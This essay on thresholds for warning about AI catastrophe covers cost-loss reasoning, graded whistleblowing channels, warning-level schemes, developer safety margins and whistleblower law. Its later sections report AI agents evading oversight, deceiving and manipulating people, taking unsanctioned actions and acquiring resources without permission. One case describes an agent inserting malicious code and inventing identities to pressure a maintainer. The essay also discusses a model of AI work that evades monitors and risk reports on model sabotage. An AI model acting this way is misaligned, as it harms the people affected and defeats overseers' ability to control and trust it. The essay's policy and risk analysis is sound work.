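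Some philosophers would ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon suggested treating probabilities below about 1 in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within the next day and does not worry about it. But if a million independent dangers each have a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, ignoring all of them means ignoring a 63% chance that at least one occurs.

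It is also unclear whether Buffon's limit should apply to the probability of a catastrophe or to the probability that a warning prevents one. Hubinger's 10% is far above the limit, but if a warning has an e of 0.0005, the chance that it prevents a catastrophe is only 0.005%, which is below it. If everyone who could warn applied the limit to the second probability, nobody would warn, even if many warnings together would be effective.

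It is better to discount a probability for resting on poor evidence than for being small. The mugger raises his offer without giving new evidence, and Pascal has reason to think that a stranger is less likely to deliver a vast reward than a modest one. If Pascal's probability falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. A listener can treat warnings the same way, asking what evidence supports p and ignoring any increase in L that comes without more evidence. But this requires assessing the arguments about AI, which people hoped to avoid by appealing to the size of the loss.

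A warning can also cause harm, and including that chance changes the calculation more than setting a maximum does. Let h be the probability that the warning brings about a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, for example by making a rival hurry. The warning is then worthwhile only if

(pe − h)L > C.

If L is unlimited, C no longer matters, but pe must still be greater than h. A larger loss increases both the good and the harm the warning might do, so it cannot justify a warning that is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one.

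Even a small h can greatly raise the threshold. In the restriction example, a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction raises it from 0.004% to about 2%. Hubinger's estimate would still justify the warning, but the superforecasters' 0.38% would not. Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that restricting AI would increase the danger is a claim about h. If they are right, a warning that leads only to restrictions is harmful however large L is. The method's weakness is that h is at least as hard to estimate as p.

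### Choosing without a single probability

When people can agree on a range for p but not a single value, they can use any of several rules to decide. Suppose the range is 1% to 20%. A person who minimizes expected cost must still choose one figure, say 4%, and compare it with the break-even probability.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, instead considers how much worse each choice could turn out than the better one. Suppose a warning averts losses of 20 times its cost, so eL is 20C. If p is 1%, the warning costs C and averts 0.2C on average, so warning is worse than silence by 0.8C. If p is 20%, the warning averts 4C on average, so silence is worse by 3C. The largest possible regret is 0.8C for warning and 3C for silence, so the rule favors warning. Barnett's test of misjudged odds compared mistakes in much the same way.

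One precautionary rule is to evaluate each choice at the probability in the range that gives it the highest expected loss, here 20%. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this approach a mathematical foundation in 1989.

| Loss averted by a warning (eL) | Break-even probability | Expected cost, with p = 4% | Minimax regret | Precautionary rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200C | 0.5% | Warn | Warn | Warn |
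| 20C | 5% | Stay silent | Warn | Warn |
| 7C | 14% | Stay silent | Stay silent | Warn |
| 4C | 25% | Stay silent | Stay silent | Stay silent |

The three rules can disagree only when the break-even probability is inside the range, so they agree in the first and last rows, where it is outside. In this model, minimax regret amounts to comparing the break-even probability with the middle of the range, 10.5%, while the precautionary rule amounts to comparing it with the top.

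The expected-cost rule assumes that the warner has a good reason to prefer 4% to the other figures. The other two rules need only the ends of the range, but they give great influence to whoever holds the most extreme defensible view. If another expert persuaded everyone that 40% was also defensible, both of these rules would favor a warning when eL is 7C, and the precautionary rule would favor one even when eL is 4C.

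Another drawback of minimax regret is that adding a third option, such as a private memo, can reverse its ranking of the first two, even if the warner would never choose the third. The precautionary rule can support either choice when both could end in catastrophe. Someone who fears superintelligence can use it to demand a pause, and someone who fears that a pause would help a reckless rival can use it to oppose one. Anyone who minimizes expected cost could accept the milder version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which governments should not postpone cost-effective measures just because they lack full scientific certainty.

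If p could be anything from 0 to 100%, minimax regret gives the same answer as assuming that p is 50%, and the precautionary rule gives the same answer as assuming that catastrophe is certain. Anyone who used either rule to decide without probabilities, as people sometimes recommend, would therefore treat an invented danger exactly like a well-supported one with the same C and eL.

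## Graded warnings and thresholds fixed in advance

A researcher who suspects a catastrophe can tell a manager, report confidentially to a regulator, make a public statement or call for development to stop. These steps differ in cost and in how much of the loss they avert, so each has its own break-even probability.

### A ladder of channels

Suppose an AI disaster would cause $100 billion in losses. The values of C and e in the table are invented, and C includes the expected cost of the response.

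| Step | Cost (C) | Share of the loss averted (e) | Better than silence if p is above | Better than the step before if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | $2 million | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Confidential report to a regulator | $20 million | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Public statement | $100 million | 3% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Call to halt development | $1 billion | 10% | 10% | 12.9% |

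The thresholds should come from the last column, which divides the extra cost of each step by the extra loss it averts. Compared with staying silent, a researcher who puts the danger at 4% would gain $20 million on average by making a public statement but $40 million by going to the regulator.

The threshold for each step depends on how well the step below it works. If the regulator became more responsive and a confidential report averted 2% of the loss, the threshold for a public statement would rise from 5.3% to 8%. If the regulator ignored most reports and e fell to 0.6%, a confidential report would never be the best choice, and the researcher should go straight from an internal report to a public statement at 3.9%. A government that wants fewer public warnings can therefore reduce them by taking confidential reports seriously. The top step, a call to halt, would not be justified at any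 probability if officials dismissed it as extreme and it averted less of the loss than a public statement.

Lost credibility widens the gap between the steps, because only a few colleagues hear about a mistaken internal report, while many people hear about a mistaken public warning. Anonymity, which reduces the fear of blame, is also easier to arrange inside a company than in the press.

A researcher can also escalate one step at a time and learn from each response. A good explanation from a manager lowers p, while a manager's refusal to look shows that the internal channel has a low e. But escalating gradually delays any public statement. If two lower steps take three months each and the chance of losing the opportunity to act is 5% a month, the delay reduces the expected benefit of a public statement by 26%.

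For human extinction, the costs of the steps hardly affect which one to choose. With L at $80 quadrillion, the highest threshold in the table falls to about 1 in 6 million. The researcher should then choose the step that most reduces the chance of extinction, after subtracting any chance that the step causes it. By that measure, a call to halt could be worse than a confidential report if it lets a reckless rival take the lead.

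### Stating a probability instead of sounding an alarm

The people who hear a warning have their own thresholds for acting. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 6% chance that a new AI system will enable a severe attack on power grids. A grid operator should install a cheap safeguard if the chance is above 1%. A regulator should order an inspection if it is above 5%, and a legislature should ban the system if it is above 20%.

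If the researcher sounds an alarm whenever the probability is above 5%, the legislature can't tell whether the danger is 6% or 60%. If the probability were 3%, there would be no alarm and the operator would leave the grid unprotected. If the researcher instead publishes an estimate of 6%, the operator and the regulator know to act and the legislature knows to wait. Thompson made the same case for frost forecasts in 1952. The researcher doesn't need to know other people's costs, but must still decide whether publishing the estimate is worthwhile.

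Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested whether people make better decisions with a probability or with plain advice. In their first study, 240 students each played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid the risk of losing 100 tokens. All knew the loss would happen in half the rounds on average. Some also saw the exact probability for each round, some saw only advice to pay or to take the risk, some saw both, and some saw neither.

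For half of the students, protection cost 75 tokens, so it was worth buying only when the probability was above 75%. They usually took the risk, so following a warning meant breaking a habit. When they should have paid, 88% of decisions were correct with the probability, 62% with advice and 82% with both. When they should have taken the risk as usual, advice did slightly better than the probability, by 86% to 81%. The pattern was the same for the other half, who usually paid because protection cost only 25 tokens. The probability was much more effective than advice in getting them to break their habit, which here meant taking the risk.

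False alarms help to explain the difference. According to the coefficients in the paper, each earlier wrong forecast lowered a student's odds of following an unusual forecast by about 9% if the student saw only advice and by about 5% otherwise. In a second study, Bolton and Katok told some students how the advice was calculated. This slightly reduced the effect of false alarms but did not significantly improve decisions. An AI researcher who explains the reasoning behind a call for action should therefore also give the probability.

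The experiment probably understates the advantage of probabilities, because everyone in a group faced the same costs, so the same advice suited them all. Bolton and Katok note that advice can be right for one person and wrong for another, but they did not test this. But the students also saw exact probabilities and learned the outcome within seconds, and people who hear a warning about AI can do neither. In LeClerc and Joslyn's salting experiment, adding a probability also helped more than reducing false alarms.

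Outside the laboratory, audiences often omit or ignore the probability in a warning. Newspapers shorten "more than 10% within a decade" to a headline that AI could kill everyone, and the villagers in Woods's parable hear "5%" and still call the boy an alarmist. If everyone does this, publishing even a small probability is like sounding an alarm with a very low threshold. Someone who publishes an estimate of 2% has in effect shouted "wolf" with a 98% chance of being wrong. Even students shown the probability on screen in every round lost some trust after false alarms.

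Combining both kinds of information may be a partial remedy, since the format that did so kept most of the benefits of each. The researcher could say that the chance is 6%, that grid operators should install the safeguard now, and that the evidence doesn't yet support a ban. A listener who forgets the number may still remember that the researcher opposed a ban for now.

### Three warning schemes for AI

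Several groups have proposed warning levels for AI with the triggers fixed in advance. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for approaching threats. EleutherAI, an AI research group, published a mathematical model in 2026 of whether people will keep control of AI that builds more AI. An accompanying sketch divides the possibilities into green, orange and red zones. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from the rules that regulators imposed on banks after the 2008 financial crisis.

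| Scheme | What triggers a level | What follows | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five warning levels | Kinds of AI misbehavior, and whether they appear in research or in real use | No set response for each level | None given |
| Three zones | The risk of an AI takeover, and how well monitors can measure it | Policy changes in orange to return to green; red means that the guarantees have failed | Not given for the zones, but the model's simulations imply some |
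| Bank-style buffers | Scores for potential damage, testing and robustness | Restrictions on the model, more testing and independent audits | None given |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues watch for seven kinds of misbehavior, including deception, manipulation, resistance to shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. At Level 0, nobody has seen any of them. At Level 1, they appear only in research, and at Level 2 there are isolated incidents in real use or several research findings of the same kind. Signs of Level 3 include consistent patterns across different uses and two kinds of misbehavior in the same system. Signs of Level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more kinds of misbehavior in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, controls have failed and large-scale harm is occurring.

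The Institute for Security and Technology applied the scheme in August. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates three sets of incidents at Level 2: OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, Claude models reached three organizations' real systems during tests, and AI agents took unsanctioned actions in tests at the UK AI Security Institute. In the most serious UK case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

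The think tank found three kinds of misbehavior in that case: deception, manipulation and unauthorized acquisition of resources. Under its own scheme, two kinds in the same system are a mark of Level 3, and three in a single case are a mark of Level 4. The British institute found no resulting harm, which is a reason not to choose Level 4. But the scheme doesn't make clear how many of a level's marks an incident must have, so careful readers could disagree about the level. Fixing levels in advance is supposed to prevent such disagreement, which adds noise to the signal.

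Officials who learn that the world has moved from Level 1 to Level 2 also don't know what to do differently, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave practical countermeasures to later publications. They warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, so most of the useful lead time is at the lower levels, where the evidence is weakest. In all the incidents that the think tank rated, testers had turned off some safeguards, nobody was monitoring in real time and there was a route to the internet, so the incidents are weaker evidence about how AI behaves in normal use.

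EleutherAI classifies the work AI does to build new AI as cooperative or uncooperative. Uncooperative work evades oversight and tends to produce more AI that does the same. In the central estimate, the uncooperative share grows from 5% to about 25%. A share above 10% counts as high risk in the model. EleutherAI presents the model as a proof of concept, not a working warning system.

The simulations can still be used to estimate how well one alarm would work. In 35% of the simulated futures, uncooperative work stays below the 10% line. Suppose monitors check when AI contributes as much to AI research as people do, and the alarm goes off if they see more misbehavior than today. Uncooperative work then stays below the line in 29% of futures with an alarm, compared with 60% of those without one. These figures imply a hit rate of about 88% and a false alarm rate of about 67%, which give a d′ of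 only about 0.75. If the monitors check again when AI contributes five times as much as people, the rates are about 93% and 49%, and d′ is about 1.5.

At the growth rate EleutherAI assumes, waiting for the better reading would take about a year. But in a quarter of the bad futures where the uncooperative share ever passes 20%, it does so within about five months. The absence of warning signs doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, because for every good future in the simulations, there is a bad one in which observed misbehavior stays within two percentage points of its level in the good one.

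The three zones deal with this by putting a buffer before the danger. In green, the risk is low and monitoring works. In orange both are still true, but the margin has shrunk and officials need to act. In red, monitoring may be too unreliable to show how bad things are, so the warning has to come earlier. The width of the orange zone should depend on how fast things can get worse. If the uncooperative share could grow by half a percentage point a month and officials need six months to respond, orange must begin at 7% for red to begin at 10%. If monitors see only half of all misbehavior, as the central estimate assumes, the alarm should go off when they observe 3.5%. The model puts today's figure at about 2.5%. (The growth rate and response time are invented.)

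The model assumes that correction never falls on cooperative AI by mistake, so it can't be used to estimate how much useful work a false alarm would stop, and that loss matters for setting any of these thresholds.

Mehta gives the most detailed account of what should follow a warning. In the first layer of the proposal, laboratories and independent researchers report dangerous capabilities or security failures to a government clearinghouse, which passes the reports to expert groups with responses agreed in advance. The second layer scores each model that a laboratory uses internally. One score, an estimate of the damage the model could do, is the amount of computation used to train it multiplied by its autonomy and its reach, each rated from 0 to 1. The other scores measure how thoroughly people have tested the model and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure.

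In a worked example, a model's training took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. With an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15, its damage score is 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the top tier's boundary of 5 × 10²⁵. But the laboratory disclosed only part of what the model can do, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses those upper values, so that a laboratory that hides information faces stricter rules. They raise the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the model in the top tier.

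The same model had 1,680 hours of testing, but the laboratory's own staff did most of it. Only 588 hours count toward the required 1,000, because hours from testers who lacked independence or full access are discounted. The model also falls short on robustness. The laboratory must then isolate it from most of the network, stop it from writing to production software until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools.

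Mehta calls these boundaries illustrative and proposes exercises to calibrate them. The damage score mainly measures how bad a failure would be, which is closer to L than to p. It is also modeled on scores that banks gamed. Mehta acknowledges the objection that precise-looking ratios could create false assurance. Still, a false alarm here would cause only some testing and delay, which justifies a fairly low threshold.

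### Why developers leave a safety margin

Developers also set thresholds for their own models. One reason to fix these in advance is that a company choosing its limit after seeing the test results may be tempted to pick one that the new model falls just within, and it can always find such a limit.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, argue for setting the limit well short of the danger because tests may miss some of what a model can do, users can get around safeguards, and nobody can recall a model after publishing its weights. They suggest acting when a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk, before the increase becomes severe. For a model whose weights will be public, that could mean a limit halfway to the skill of a human expert.

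They also suggest that a developer could compare the limit with the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the average. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 10 percentage points on how much a model may raise novices' success at a dangerous task. A trial finds an increase of 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 15. The average is within the limit, but the upper end is not, so the developer can't rule out an increase above the limit.

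This rule caps the miss rate, whereas Neyman and Pearson's method caps the false alarm rate. A model whose true effect is exactly 10 points would pass only 2.5% of the time. But the rule also produces many false alarms. In a trial of this size, a harmless model whose true effect is 5 points would fail about 71% of the time. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger trial when the interval overlaps the limit. With about 12 times as many participants, the harmless model would almost always pass, and the miss rate would still be 2.5%.

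Anthropic has acted because danger was hard to rule out. Its policy required a special safety case for any model able to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users' work, as it had already promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Publishing a report is a much smaller sacrifice than withholding a model, so a company can justify it at a much lower probability of danger.

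A safety margin also requires a forecast. An early version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep its ordinary safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. But in October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it could not use its methods to predict confidently whether a model would stay below a threshold through the sixfold increase in scale that the previous policy had mentioned as a buffer.

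One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, can be met while the risk is still uncertain. It applies to AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets if it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The policy recommends that developers then make a strong argument that such sabotage will not happen. The argument can be simple while the risk is only plausible, but must draw on more evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

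Another threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In a study of Anthropic, METR estimated that the rate had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR may have used a different baseline, but the estimate shows how much the rule for handling uncertainty matters, because a company would treat the threshold as crossed if it used the upper end of the range but not if it used the lower end.

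According to the policy, Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This leaves much of the judgment for later, even though the wording is fixed in advance. The wording can also change, and the July policy was the fifth version of 2026.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed even more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the terms used here, a pause by one company has a low e and might do harm. The argument is reasonable, but convenient for a company that would lose business by pausing.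 The change also makes the threshold less informative to outsiders, who can no longer infer from continued development that Anthropic considers its safeguards adequate.

### How much evidence a whistleblower needs

The law also sets thresholds for some warnings. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists California's Senate Bill 53 among recent legal frameworks relevant to loss of control. The bill, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the bill's other rules.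 A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include an AI system evading its developer's control.

Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and a good-faith belief is enough for such a report. The law therefore requires less evidence for the lowest level of warning than for the next, in line with the cost-loss rule.

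The law sets no probability threshold. It tests the grounds for an employee's belief, so an employee can meet the test and still turn out to be wrong. Someone with good evidence of a 5% chance of disaster could argue that this is a substantial danger, though a court might disagree. A general forecast like Coxon's less easily meets the requirement that the danger be "specific". He might not have qualified anyway, because the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents and does not extend to posts on X.

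In August 2026 the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive began to cover breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true at the time. They can report to their employer or directly to the authorities. If they go public, they are normally protected only if they first reported to the authorities and received no adequate response within a set period, usually three months. They can skip that step if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities would retaliate or fail to act.

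The directive covers breaches of law, so it would not protect someone who reported a danger that involved no breach. California's law would, if the danger were specific and substantial enough. But only the European rules can protect a public statement, and a researcher who expects a catastrophe within weeks could make one immediately under those rules.
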